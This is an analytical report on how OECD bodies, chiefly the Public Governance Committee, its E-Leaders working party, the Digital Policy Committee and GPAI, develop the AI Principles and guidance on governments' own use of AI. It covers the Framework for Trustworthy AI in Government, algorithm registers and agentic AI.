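# The OECD E-Leaders' work on AI in government and the OECD AI Principles

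## The OECD bodies that work on AI and what each is charged with

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries and headquarters in Paris. It gathers comparable data on its members, reviews their policies and sets standards that governments agree to follow. In May 2019 it adopted a Recommendation on artificial intelligence (AI), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation contains five principles for anyone who builds or uses AI and five recommendations to governments, which together are called the OECD AI Principles.

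Two OECD committees are relevant to this report. The Digital Policy Committee (DPC) proposed the Principles and reports on how countries carry them out. The Public Governance Committee (PGC) studies how public administrations run, which now includes how they use AI. Its working party for senior officials in charge of digital government is called the E-Leaders. The two committees' work overlaps when a public body uses AI, such as when a tax office installs a chatbot.

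### Who decides and who drafts

The Council, where ambassadors from the member countries sit with the European Commission, is the OECD's "official overarching decision-making body" (OECD, 2024). The Council creates committees, and the committees create working parties and expert groups to assist them, according to the OECD's online guide to these bodies. Governments send their own officials to committees and working parties.

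The secretariat, a permanent staff, does the research and drafting. Within it, the Directorate for Public Governance (GOV) serves the PGC, and the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (STI) serves the DPC. The OECD's *E-Leaders Handbook on the Governance of Digital Government*, for example, grew out of an October 2018 meeting of E-Leaders, where delegates from 32 countries agreed that they wanted to understand the subject better. They gave the research and drafting to the secretariat, and the OECD credits named GOV analysts with the chapters. Papers are numbered by directorate and committee, so one numbered GOV/PGC/EGOV comes from GOV and goes to the PGC's working party on digital government, while one numbered DSTI/CDEP/AIGO comes from STI and falls under the DPC.

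Only the OECD Council adopts Decisions, which legally bind members, and Recommendations, which do not. A Recommendation is a political commitment that the countries accepting it, called Adherents, should do their best to carry out. Committees propose Decisions and Recommendations to the Council, approve reports, and "declassify" them, the OECD's term for formally allowing publication.

### The Public Governance Committee and the E-Leaders

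The PGC has a broad mandate. In the *Resolution of the Council revising the mandate of the Public Governance Committee* (2021), the OECD Council asked it to help countries develop policies that strengthen public institutions, and set twelve intermediate objectives, on subjects ranging from civil servants' skills to procurement and civic space. The resolution mentions digital technology in the preamble and again under the design of public services, where it lists "experimentation with adoption of disruptive technologies". It does not mention AI, but the PGC can still work on AI because its general responsibility for government includes public services and the software that delivers them.

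The same resolution requires the PGC to co-operate with other committees on public governance. It names only the Committee of Senior Budget Officials, not the DPC. The mandate ran to 31 December 2024. The OECD still listed the PGC in January 2026, with nine subsidiary bodies directly under it, which implies that the Council has since renewed or extended the mandate.

The E-Leaders, officially the Working Party of Senior Digital Government Officials, run digital government in their home countries. *OECD E-Leaders*, by New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, dates the group to 2008 and describes yearly meetings that people from business and academia also attend. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) hosted the November 2025 meeting and reports that 60 E-Leaders attended. They discussed human-centred services, data governance, digital identity and how to pay for digital projects.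 One session covered how to measure AI's effect on efficiency, productivity and services.

The clearest record of the E-Leaders' assignments is what the Council asks the PGC to do "through E-Leaders". Most of these tasks concern the PGC's own standard, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Digital Government Strategies* (2014). Its introduction gives cloud computing, social media and mobile technology as examples of new technologies. The standard has three parts, which cover openness and engagement, governance and co-ordination, and the capacities a government needs to put a digital strategy into practice. Thirteen member countries, including Estonia, Korea and the United Kingdom, formed a task force in 2012 to prepare the standard, and the DPC's predecessor commented on the draft.

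At the last review, the OECD (2024) reported to the Council that the digital government Recommendation, unrevised since 2014, "does not require a revision at this time" and proposed to report again in five years, which would be 2029. Other documents supplement the Recommendation but do not replace it, including good practice principles on data ethics in the public sector, the Digital Government Index, which scores countries' progress, and GOV's 2025 Framework for Trustworthy AI in Government.

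The way that report was approved also shows the limits of the E-Leaders' authority. They commented on a first draft and discussed a second at their meeting of 21 November 2023. The secretariat then circulated the draft to the PGC and the DPC, and the PGC approved the final version on 7 March 2024.

### The Digital Policy Committee and its working party on AI

The DPC is the older body in digital matters. It began as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy, which a Council resolution set up in 1982. It later became the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), an abbreviation that still appears in many document numbers, and took its present name in 2024. Its delegates come from member countries and partners, and outside groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community take part in its work on AI.

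AI has had its own working party there since 2022, the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO). In older papers, the same abbreviation refers to an informal group of more than 50 experts who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to do preparatory work for the Principles. The present AIGO is an official body. *About AIGO* describes its members as mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy, and its "key priority" as helping governments implement the AI Principles. The working party directs the DPC's work programme on AI, which covers the analysis of national AI policies, impact assessment, measurement and foresight. It also develops tools and guidance.

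The two working parties draw their members from different offices within each government. AIGO's delegates typically write or co-ordinate a national AI strategy, while E-Leaders run their government's digital services. In a small country, one official might do both jobs.

The DPC line also includes a public website, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which the OECD launched in February 2020. When the Council adopted the Principles, it told the committee to provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy. The website partly fulfilled that instruction, with a database of national policies, indicators and a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. A network of outside experts began at the same time. The experts are unpaid volunteers, and under their terms of reference they cannot take official decisions or issue guidance on the OECD's behalf.

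OECD.AI was meant to serve more than the DPC. In a strategy paper on digital transformation that went to the Council in April 2024, the OECD (2024) suggested making the site the hub for all of the organisation's AI work, with each directorate in charge of its own space. The OECD acknowledged a "coordination challenge" as more committees took up digital questions. It also listed evidence on the use of AI in the public sector among its priorities, but did not assign the work to either committee.

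### The ten Principles and the public agency as an "AI actor"

In shortened form, the ten Principles in the current text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) are these:

| Principles for all who build or use AI | Recommendations to governments |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Benefits for people and the planet | 2.1 Put money into AI research |
| 1.2 Respect for law, rights and democracy, with fairness and privacy | 2.2 Widen access to data, computing power and knowledge about AI |
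| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | 2.3 Adapt policies and rules so that trustworthy AI can move from research into use |
| 1.4 Systems that are robust, secure and safe | 2.4 Teach people the skills they need and prepare for changes in work |
| 1.5 Accountability | 2.5 Work with other countries |

The Council has changed the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an "AI system", mainly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content and that some systems keep changing after deployment. On 3 May 2024 it added references to misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and specified what people should learn about a system that affects them. It also asked for mechanisms to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and moved the passages on traceability and risk management under accountability.

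The Principles cover government offices that use AI, although nothing in them is addressed to public agencies by name. They define AI actors as "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", which expressly includes organisations that deploy or operate AI, and they make no exception for public bodies. The Council "calls on all AI actors" to put the five values-based principles into practice according to their roles. A welfare agency that runs a model to flag doubtful claims is an AI actor because it operates an AI system, whether it wrote the model or bought it.

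Under the text, such an agency should tell claimants when they are dealing with an AI system, and give people harmed by its output enough information to challenge that output. It should keep the datasets, processes and decisions behind the system traceable, and manage risk at every phase from design to retirement. Much of this is qualified by phrases such as "where feasible and useful" or "appropriate to the context", and none of it is legally binding, but the agency's government has made a political commitment to promote and implement all of it.

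The second half of the Recommendation is less help to the agency, although it is addressed to governments. It treats them as funders of research, regulators, trainers of the workforce and partners in international co-operation. It mentions public services once, in 2.4, where the Council asks governments to promote the responsible use of AI at work and includes the quality of public services among the benefits. The ten Principles leave the buying, testing and supervision of a ministry's own systems to further guidance.

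### The clause that ties the committees together

The formal link between the two lines is a short phrase in the Council's instruction to the DPC. When the Council adopted the Recommendation in 2019, it told the DPC "to monitor, in consultation with other relevant Committees, the implementation" of the text and to report within five years. The resulting report to the Council quotes this instruction (OECD, 2024).

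Under the revised closing instructions, the DPC is to act "through its Working Party on AI Governance", which did not exist in 2019. The clause no longer includes the verb "monitor" and requires the DPC to "report to Council, in consultation with other relevant committees", on implementation, dissemination and continued relevance. The next report is due within five years of the revision, by May 2029, the same year as the PGC's next report on digital government. Later reports are due at least every ten years.

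The wording gives the PGC only a limited claim to be consulted. The Council does not name the PGC or define which committees are "relevant". As the committee for public administration, the PGC presumably qualifies whenever the question is government use of AI. The duty to consult also applies only to the reporting clause. A separate clause instructs the DPC to develop practical guidance on the Principles and does not require it to consult anyone. If the two committees co-ordinate their guidance for public agencies, they do so under the PGC's general duty to co-operate or by habit.

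The two standards have partly different signatories. Each had 46 Adherents at the time of its 2024 report: the 38 OECD members and eight non-members. Of the non-members, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Peru had accepted both standards. Malta, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine had accepted only the AI standard, and Kazakhstan, Morocco, Panama and Russia only the digital government standard (the OECD suspended Russia from its meetings in March 2022).

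### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

In 2024 the OECD's AI work under the DPC was reorganised to include a joint body with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). GPAI had started in 2020 with fifteen founding members as a separate initiative to bring governments and AI experts together. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), its terms of reference, made the values in the AI Principles the common ground of its members. The hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. GPAI's members then had a choice between a secretariat outside the OECD and a joint body with it. They chose the joint body in March 2024 and announced it in New Delhi that July. The OECD said one reason for the change was to reduce costs and duplication.

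The rules are in a concept note that GPAI (2024) approved in June 2024. The main working body is the Plenary, where every member country has a seat. It meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's business but makes no decisions. The GPAI Council, a meeting of ministers, is above the Plenary and gives general direction and endorses results. It is a different body from the OECD Council. The former expert groups of GPAI and the OECD merged into one expert community, which now has more than 500 members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

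The secretariat outlines each report, and the outline goes through the Steering Group to the Plenary. The secretariat and the experts then write a full draft, which the Plenary approves and declassifies. The report is published with both logos. The DPC has no separate step in this process. Experts can also run projects outside the agreed programme. Members have three weeks to comment on proposals for these projects, and the results carry a separate, affiliated brand.

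The founders seem to have cared most about the phrase "equal footing", judging by how often it recurs. The New Delhi Declaration (GPAI, 2024) promised that all members would take part in activities and decisions "without distinction or disparities". India and Senegal, which are not OECD members, can therefore delay a GPAI report just as Germany can. Ministers repeated the equal-footing commitment at the GPAI Council in February 2026, according to the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026). Malta and Saudi Arabia joined that month, bringing the membership to 46 countries by the OECD's count. Countries that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget owe 20,000 euros a year, down from the 54,000 that GPAI members paid previously.

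That equality does not extend to revising the AI Recommendation, which is still an OECD legal instrument. The OECD Council revises it on the DPC's proposal, and GPAI members from outside the OECD have no vote there. The concept note also gives the PGC and the E-Leaders no place in the partnership. A government may send a digital government official to the Plenary, but the people who set up the partnership came from AI policy. The Slovak chair of AIGO shared the chair with India for the rest of 2024, and AIGO's bureau joined GPAI's own steering committee to form the first Steering Group.

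The public record does not show whether AIGO's delegates held a separate meeting in 2026 or now meet only as part of the GPAI Plenary. AIGO continues on paper, since its web page still describes it in the present tense and the current Recommendation still instructs the DPC to work through it. A 2025 OECD report calls GPAI a "project" of the DPC, which fits GPAI's absence from the top level of the January 2026 list of bodies. The same list shows five subsidiary bodies under the DPC but does not name them.

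## How the AI Principles become guidance for governments that use AI

The OECD Council told the DPC to write practical guidance on the AI Principles, but the guidance for public agencies has come mostly from GOV. GOV's main text is the Framework for Trustworthy AI in Government, published in *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* (2025), a chapter of the report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Governments formally accept the Principles but not the Framework, which offers advice, with examples from many countries, on how to follow the Principles inside government.

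GOV had made two earlier attempts. *Hello, World*, a 2019 primer by Berryhill and colleagues, explained to officials how AI works and what it might mean for the public sector. Some of its advice remains in the Framework, such as starting from the problem and only then asking whether AI is the right tool. A 2024 paper, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence: Are governments ready?*, set out a preliminary framework that already contained the seven "enablers" described below. According to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, the opening chapter of the 2025 report, the 2024 paper also concluded that governments were paying too much attention to preventing harm and too little to enabling good uses. That judgement carried over into the Framework.

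### Why GOV wrote separate guidance for government

The 2025 report is about governments that build and use AI themselves, whereas international debate about AI mostly treats governments as regulators or investors. The OECD argues that governments have a "duty of care for the public good" beyond that of companies, especially in law enforcement, immigration control, welfare benefits and fraud prevention.

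People in these situations usually cannot go elsewhere. A customer who distrusts a bank's automated credit check can try another bank, but an asylum seeker has to deal with the country's immigration authority. The OECD calls this degree of choice "optionality" and lists it among the factors that make an AI system more or less risky. The others are how serious and likely the harm is and how many people it could affect.

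A public body also has to serve the people whom a system handles badly. In Norway, automation let most families receive child benefit without applying for it. The rest, who disproportionately had low incomes, still had to apply by hand. Human review does not always help, because officials may defer to the AI. The OECD notes that some government systems require staff to write a justification whenever they go against the AI's advice, which gives them a reason to agree with it.

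GOV's last argument, about accountability, is that people expect more openness from governments than from companies because governments spend public money and act in the public's name. The European Union's AI Act reflects this expectation by treating systems that assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk and banning social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour or personal traits.

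The OECD also cites its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects press reports. By April 2025, a quarter of the monitor's 14,981 incidents concerned "government, security and defence". This is weak evidence about public services, since the category includes the military. The case for separate guidance is strongest where an agency makes decisions about individuals, and weaker where it uses AI much as a company would, such as to summarise its own meetings.

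### Enablers, guardrails and engagement

The OECD names seven enablers that an agency needs before it can use AI well: governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement and partnerships.

Governance includes leadership, strategy and a clear division of responsibility. In its work with countries, the OECD found confusion about who had the authority to set rules. Governance also includes room to experiment. Australia, for example, tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant for six months with more than 7,700 public servants, who felt it improved their summaries and first drafts.

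The OECD advises governments to train AI systems on data that represents the people they will serve, and to make government data easier to reuse. For infrastructure, it recommends shared tools, such as the common service that more than 60 agencies in Singapore have used to build over 100 chatbots. It says ordinary staff need a general understanding of AI, while leaders, digital professionals and specialists need to know more.

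The other three enablers are about money and suppliers. Governments should check whether AI projects deliver what they promised. France, for example, tracks every state digital project that costs more than nine million euros. Governments can also use contracts to impose conditions. Barcelona's procurement clauses keep data about residents in public ownership even when a private company collects it. Partnerships bring in expertise that a government lacks, as when Portugal worked with several companies on a virtual assistant for public services.

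Guardrails are the controls on how agencies use AI. They include policy levers, which range from ethical principles and guidance to binding law. Transparency tools let the public see which systems an agency uses and how those systems work.

Governments manage risk both before and after a system goes into use. In Canada, federal agencies must complete an impact assessment for automated decision systems, and the resulting risk score determines what else they must do. Audits check systems already in use. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine major government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements, which exposed the government to bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The OECD also reports criticism that impact assessments can miss psychological harm and often leave out some of the people affected, and that a poor audit can make a bad system look safe.

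The last guardrail is oversight by bodies that can examine an agency from outside, such as national audit offices, ombudsmen, parliaments and specialised regulators. In 2023, Spain created an agency to supervise AI.

Engagement means consulting the people a system will affect. The OECD's suggestions include citizens' assemblies, talks with civil servants and their unions, and tests with users. Engagement also includes co-operation between countries, and the OECD gives the E-Leaders and their thematic group on AI as an example. The OECD says this group could propose a non-binding legal instrument specifically on AI in government.

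The OECD recommends that a government do all of this gradually, under a plan that fits the country's institutions and technical capacity.

### The ten Principles set against the Framework

The OECD says that the Framework as a whole helps governments align their actions with the Principles, but it does not match each Principle to a part of the Framework. A table in *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions*, another chapter of the OECD's 2025 report, describes each Principle in a sentence without connecting it to the three pillars. The Framework chapter cites specific Principles only in discussing transparency, where it refers to those on transparency and accountability. An asterisk marks those two links below. The others are inferences from similar subject matter.

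| Principle | Enablers | Guardrails | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Benefits for people and the planet | Checking that AI suits the problem; investment | – | Citizens and users |
| 1.2 Law, rights, fairness and privacy | Representative data | Laws; impact assessments | Affected groups; unions |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | – | Transparency tools* | – |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Experiments and testing | Risk assessments; audits | – |
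| 1.5 Accountability | Clear responsibilities | Transparency tools*; audits; oversight bodies | – |
| 2.1 AI research | Partnerships | – | – |
| 2.2 Data, computing power and knowledge | Data; infrastructure | – | – |
| 2.3 Policies and rules | Experiments | Binding and non-binding levers | – |
| 2.4 Skills and changes in work | Skills | – | Civil servants and unions |
| 2.5 International co-operation | – | International agreements | Work across borders |

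Research (2.1) gets little attention, which is reasonable in guidance for agencies that mostly use AI. The environmental part of 1.1 also gets little attention. The OECD discusses the energy and water that data centres consume and notes a trend towards smaller models, but none of the guardrails addresses environmental impact.

The omission under Principle 1.4 is more serious. Since 2024 this Principle has called for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a harmful system, but the Framework contains no measure devoted to doing so. Tests before launch and audits afterwards may catch a faulty system, and the OECD says agencies should be able to abandon experiments quickly. But an agency that has found a fault also needs someone with the authority to switch the system off, and a way to keep paying benefits in the meantime.

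The closest match in the 2025 report is a US policy described in the opening chapter, which requires federal agencies to have a plan to stop using any "high-impact" system that performs inadequately until they have fixed it. The OECD does not turn this rule into general advice.

Part of the reason may be that the OECD's summary of Principle 1.4 is outdated. It covers safe functioning throughout a system's life and continual assessment of risks but, like the text before the 2024 revision, leaves out override and decommissioning.

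The gap will matter more as governments adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In a September 2026 post listed on OECD.AI's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, an OECD working group on agentic AI in government discussed how to keep AI safe when it acts on a government's behalf.

### From Principle 1.3 to a public register

Transparency is the easiest Principle to trace from the general text to something a citizen can look up. Principle 1.3 covers only the provision of information, including what people need to challenge an output. In the Framework, the OECD goes slightly further and also asks governments for "mechanisms to challenge outcomes".

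But the transparency tools it then describes only provide information. An agency can list its systems in a public register, publish their source code, or show a notice when someone uses an online service that relies on an algorithm. People can also file freedom of information requests, but the OECD warns that these often fail because of poor record-keeping or a supplier's trade secrets.

An algorithm register is meant to be the one place where anyone can find out which systems the government uses and for what. One entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes a system used by the health inspectorate (IGJ). New care providers fill in a form, and a decision tree helps the inspectorate choose which to look at first. The entry also gives the system's status ("in use") and the type of impact assessment.

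This gives people the general understanding of a system that Principle 1.3 asks for. It does less to help them challenge an output, because an entry doesn't explain individual decisions. A care provider, for example, cannot learn from it how the decision tree ranked them. French law comes closer to the Principle. It requires agencies to disclose and explain algorithm-driven decisions to the people affected, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026).

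Registers also have to be reasonably complete, but the figures in the 2025 report showed large gaps. The OECD cited the Netherlands Court of Audit's finding that only about 5% of AI systems were in the Dutch register in October 2024. The United Kingdom had published 33 records, and a parliamentary committee considered this low number a risk to public trust.

Both registers have since grown. The British one had 131 records by the time of the OECD's 2026 chapter. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024) reports that the Dutch one started with 109 entries in December 2022 and had 291 by February 2024. The Dutch register reached 675 in January 2025 and 1,421 in April 2026, according to a government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official publications site, and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

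The Dutch total more than doubled in those last fifteen months, but the share of systems the register now covers can't be worked out from that total. Agencies keep introducing new systems, and some entries are for simple rule-based tools, like the inspectorate's decision tree, that many people would not call AI.

Pressure from the Dutch parliament probably helped. Members had passed or tabled several motions about the slow progress, and ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The Algorithm Register gives monthly figures for the year to April 2026, and the largest increase, 81 new entries, came in December 2025. The OECD suggests that if a government required a published impact assessment for every AI system, as Canada does for automated decision systems, the results could fill the register without extra work.

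### Inaction as a risk

The OECD divides the risks of AI in government into five types: ethical, operational, exclusion, public resistance and inaction. It counts inaction as a risk because a government that delays using AI loses the benefits, falls behind the private sector and may become less able to regulate the technology. According to eolas Magazine, an OECD presentation of the report included the stronger claim that the risk of inaction may outweigh the risks of adoption.

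This concern affects the advice on guardrails. The OECD warns that guardrails, and the way officials interpret them, can make agencies too cautious. It asks governments to consider removing or revising those that no longer serve their purpose or that do more harm than good. (The published sentence actually refers to negative consequences that "do not outweigh their utility", presumably a slip, since those guardrails would be worth keeping.)

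On grounds of proportionality, the OECD tells governments to match the guardrails to the level of risk in each use of AI. A program that sorts incoming mail does not need the same checks as one that flags suspected welfare fraud. Applying those checks to mail sorting would take up the agency's time and give the public little added protection.

An agency that uses lighter controls for low-risk AI systems is applying the Principles in the OECD's Recommendation as written, since many of the duties depend on context. This approach is also supported by Principle 1.1, under which people should pursue beneficial outcomes "proactively", and Principle 2.3, under which governments should review and adapt their rules to encourage innovation.

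Treating inaction as a risk, however, adds to the Principles. The examples of risk in Principle 1.5 include harmful bias and threats to human rights, safety and privacy, all of which come from using AI. If missed benefits also count as a risk, an official can weigh a faster service for many people against an unjust decision about a few. The Recommendation does not describe this trade-off. In Principle 2.3, the Council was addressing governments mainly as rule-makers for the wider economy. When a government relaxes the rules on its own use of AI, it is both the rule-maker and the party those rules were restraining.

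There is little evidence on what governments lose by delaying their use of AI, and the OECD does not estimate it. Its discussion of inaction relies partly on a 2014 statement from a Stanford University project, which blamed the slow adoption of AI for "unnecessary deaths and costs". The OECD says that this conclusion still holds. It also acknowledges that most governments have no thorough way to measure the results of their AI projects, including potential harm. Without such measurements, an agency will find it hard to show that a guardrail's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

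Guardrails may even help adoption. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that people who trust public bodies with their data and expect them to regulate new technologies properly tend to be more optimistic about AI in government. This is only a correlation, and people who trust the government in general may answer all these questions favourably. But it is a reason to doubt that fewer controls would lead to faster progress.

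The Framework therefore shifts the emphasis of the Principles towards adoption, without openly contradicting them. How far it does so in practice depends on which guardrails a government removes. Dropping a duplicate approval form is an ordinary, proportionate step, but no longer giving people the information they need to challenge a decision would be much harder to reconcile with Principle 1.3.

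The OECD's language in its 2026 chapter is more balanced than before. It says that strong guardrails can stall innovation without enablers, and that strong enablers without guardrails increase exposure to risk. It also warns that guardrails may remain "symbolic rather than operational" unless governments back them with risk assessments, audits and clear procedures for deciding on high-risk uses.

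In 2025, the OECD had already warned that voluntary measures may not be enough to prevent or remedy harm from AI in the workplace, and advised governments to consider binding rules in important areas. The same concern applies to the Framework, which is also voluntary. A person who wants to contest an AI-assisted decision still has to rely on national law.

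## How the two committee lines produce work together

GOV wrote the Framework for Trustworthy AI in Government, but people from the DPC line commented on the report that contains it. After the secretariat drafts an OECD paper, colleagues in other directorates usually read it and national delegates comment on it before a committee approves it. Either committee line can take part at any of these steps, and the paper's credits usually show which did.

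### The 2024 paper

In *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, Ubaldi and Zapata (2024) argued that international standards on AI, including the AI Principles, "tend to indirectly address the public sector" and that governments needed more specific guidance. Both worked in GOV, where Barbara Ubaldi headed the digital government unit. The PGC commented on their first draft in October 2023 and the E-Leaders in December. The PGC approved and declassified the paper on 11 June 2024. The staff must have kept revising it until shortly before then, because the final text mentions the OECD Council's May 2024 changes to the AI Principles.

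The DPC line took part through its staff. Ubaldi and Zapata thank Karine Perset and Luis Aranda of STI, "among others", for their contributions, but do not mention comments from the DPC or its working party on AI, AIGO. The Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, did comment.

The DPC line also contributed indirectly, through the AI classification system it published in 2022. Ubaldi and Zapata borrowed its list of tasks that AI systems perform, such as recognition and forecasting, and added the area of government in which an agency uses the system and the benefit it expects. Sweden's Companies Registration Office, for example, has a model that reads incoming emails and sorts about 60% of them. The task is recognition, the area is internal operations, and the expected benefit is productivity. Ubaldi and Zapata chose their examples from 71 uses of AI in 31 countries,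 which the OECD had collected through its digital government survey and a call for public sector innovations.

The PGC approved the 2024 paper, according to the notice inside. A reader who saw only the cover might take it for a DPC product, because it appeared in the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers, where STI's AI division also publishes. The OECD uses the series for work on AI in many policy areas, including labour markets, education and healthcare.

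### The 2025 report

Many more people worked on the 2025 report. GOV's division for innovative, digital and open government co-ordinated the work, and the OECD credits Jamie Berryhill and Zapata with the first three chapters. A larger team from GOV, with two consultants, drafted the fourth, which contains the Framework. The fifth covers eleven functions of government, from civil service reform to justice. GOV's divisions wrote most of it, but the OECD's tax centre wrote the section on tax administration. Officials from Spain and Croatia contributed to the justice section.

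Ten STI staff, including Perset, reviewed the report, though no one from STI is among its named drafters. The OECD says that the report "benefited significantly" from the expertise of the E-Leaders, then chaired by Frank Leyman of Belgium. Delegates to the PGC, the DPC, GPAI and the committee for regional development policy also gave feedback. This was a wider consultation than in 2024, when the credits on the DPC side named only staff.

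The PGC approved and declassified the report on 5 September 2025, according to CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*. The OECD (2025) scheduled the launch for 18 September. The PGC's chair, Sapana Agrawal of the United Kingdom, was to open the session, and GOV's director was to present the report.

The DPC line therefore commented on the report but did not approve it jointly with the PGC. It had the same formal position as the regional development committee, even though the report offers guidance on Principles the DPC is responsible for. GOV's drafters could decline a comment from the DPC, but they needed the PGC's agreement to publish.

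This matters less for OECD members, because each has a seat on both committees. A government that disliked a passage could object through its PGC delegate, provided that its two ministries coordinated. GPAI members outside the OECD, such as India and Senegal, presumably could only submit comments.

The credits do not show what the reviewers wrote or what GOV changed in response. The report's outdated summary of Principle 1.4 suggests that the review had limits, since the OECD Council had revised that Principle sixteen months earlier. Reviewers from the DPC line were the most likely to notice the error, but they may have missed it or raised it without effect.

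Approval by both committees might have caught the error, but it would also have required a second round of negotiation over a long report, most of which concerns the internal business of government. The DPC could instead check only the passages that restate or interpret the Principles, which would be less work.

The PGC and the E-Leaders also commented on the *Digital Government Outlook*, the 2026 OECD report that contains the more recent chapter on AI in government.

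### Agentic AI

The DPC line started work on agentic AI first. In March 2025, Aranda opened an online meeting of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, where the experts discussed plans for a "deep dive" into the subject, according to an OECD meeting summary (2025). He and his STI colleague Kasumi Sugimoto then wrote the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), published on 13 February 2026.

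The paper went through GPAI before publication. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that GPAI's Plenary discussed it in November 2025, as did more than 190 experts at a workshop. Sixteen national delegations gave input, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, which are not OECD members. The document code, DSTI/DPC/GPAI(2025)/18/FINAL, links the paper to STI, the DPC and GPAI. PPC Land also lists business and civil society groups among the contributors, but not the PGC or the E-Leaders. GOV staff may still have commented informally, and some delegations may have asked their digital government offices for advice.

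Aranda and Sugimoto compared definitions from 18 sources. All 18 covered the system's objectives and outputs, but only four covered the data or other input it works from. From these, they defined an "AI agent" as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools where necessary to reach specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide a complex task and work on it over a longer period, with minimal human supervision.

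The paper also separates four levels of autonomy, which are easy to apply to government. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to detect overpayments:

- With *no-action autonomy*, the system recommends stopping a payment, and an official decides whether to do it.
- With *low-action autonomy*, the system proposes to stop the payment and does so only if an official approves.
- With *medium-action autonomy*, the system stops the payment unless an official steps in.
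- With *high-action autonomy*, the system stops the payment without any human involvement.

A second paper, the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), followed in mid-September and draws on interviews with organisations that build or use agentic AI. Two of its four authors came from GPAI's expert centre in Tokyo, and the others were Aranda and Sugimoto, according to PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The researchers contacted 74 organisations, and 25 agreed to take part, including some government bodies. None had given its agents unlimited autonomy. Organisations typically limited their agents' tasks and required human approval for steps that are hard to reverse, such as payments or deleting data. Nine of the 25 were Japanese, and organisations with something to hide had little reason to volunteer, so the findings show what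 some careful users do rather than what is normal.

Days later, on 25 September 2026, the E-Leaders' new Working Group on Agentic AI in Government introduced itself in a blog post, *Governing with agentic AI* (2026). The group's members come from governments in different parts of the world, with different legal systems and technical capacities, and they signed the post as a group. They want to work out what governing with agentic AI should look like in practice. They believe the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for controlling it, and say this shared problem, "more than any formal mandate", is why they chose to work together.

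The group adopted the February definition of agentic AI and called its work "complementary" to the two earlier papers because it would look more closely at government. The group appears to have published nothing else by early December 2026. The post is a statement of intent, with a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the OECD, GPAI or their member countries.

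Using one definition spares the E-Leaders months of repeated work and lets officials in both lines compare their findings. But the definition was not written for public agencies and fits them imperfectly. A single agent that stops benefit payments on its own would be an "AI agent" but not, strictly, "agentic AI". The person who loses the payment needs an explanation and an appeal whether one agent or several stopped it, so the level of autonomy matters more here than the number of agents. The group seems to have some flexibility, since it also describes an agentic system more loosely as one that plans its own steps while a person sets the goal and the limits.

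The claim that the work is complementary is plausible but untested. The September interviews already covered some government bodies, so the subjects overlap. But a few interviews are unlikely to settle the questions particular to government, such as which official is legally responsible for an agent's decision, or what records an agency must keep so that a court can review it. The E-Leaders' group will add something the DPC line has not produced if it answers these questions, but it will largely repeat the interviews if it mainly collects more examples of human approval steps.

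So far, the two lines have worked on agentic AI one after the other, using a shared vocabulary but with no visible joint drafting. The E-Leaders also have a new chair, Chris Fechner, who heads Australia's Digital Transformation Agency and held the post by June 2026, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Launch OECD Digital Government Outlook*.

### A shared website, a transparency study and a toolkit

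The E-Leaders' group published its post on OECD.AI, the website that began under the DPC. The site's "AI in Government" section has an overview, a discussion of the main issues, and pages of resources and tools. The resources include about twenty publications and blog posts, from the 2019 primer *Hello, World* to the 2025 report, as well as work on procurement, corruption and tax administration.

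GOV most likely supplies and edits this section, because most of the publications are its own and the overview presents GOV's Framework and its analysis of 200 government uses of AI. This would also fit the OECD's 2024 proposal that each directorate should run its own space on the site. The section is therefore best described as jointly hosted, with the DPC line providing the website and GOV providing most of the content. Putting a report there does not mean that the DPC has approved it.

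The overview includes some findings from the 2025 report. Among the 200 examples, AI was most common in public services, justice and civic participation, and less common in policy evaluation, tax administration and civil service reform. The OECD suggests this is because public services include more kinds of work, while tax offices face strict rules on using taxpayers' data. These figures cover only the examples the OECD collected, so they don't measure how much AI each part of government uses.

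Both lines of work also came up at an OECD forum in June 2025, which the DPC's chair moderated. Speakers first discussed a toolkit for putting the AI Principles into practice, then AI in government. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports that Costa Rica had started the toolkit project to help countries adapt the Principles to local conditions. The forum did not produce common guidance on the two subjects.

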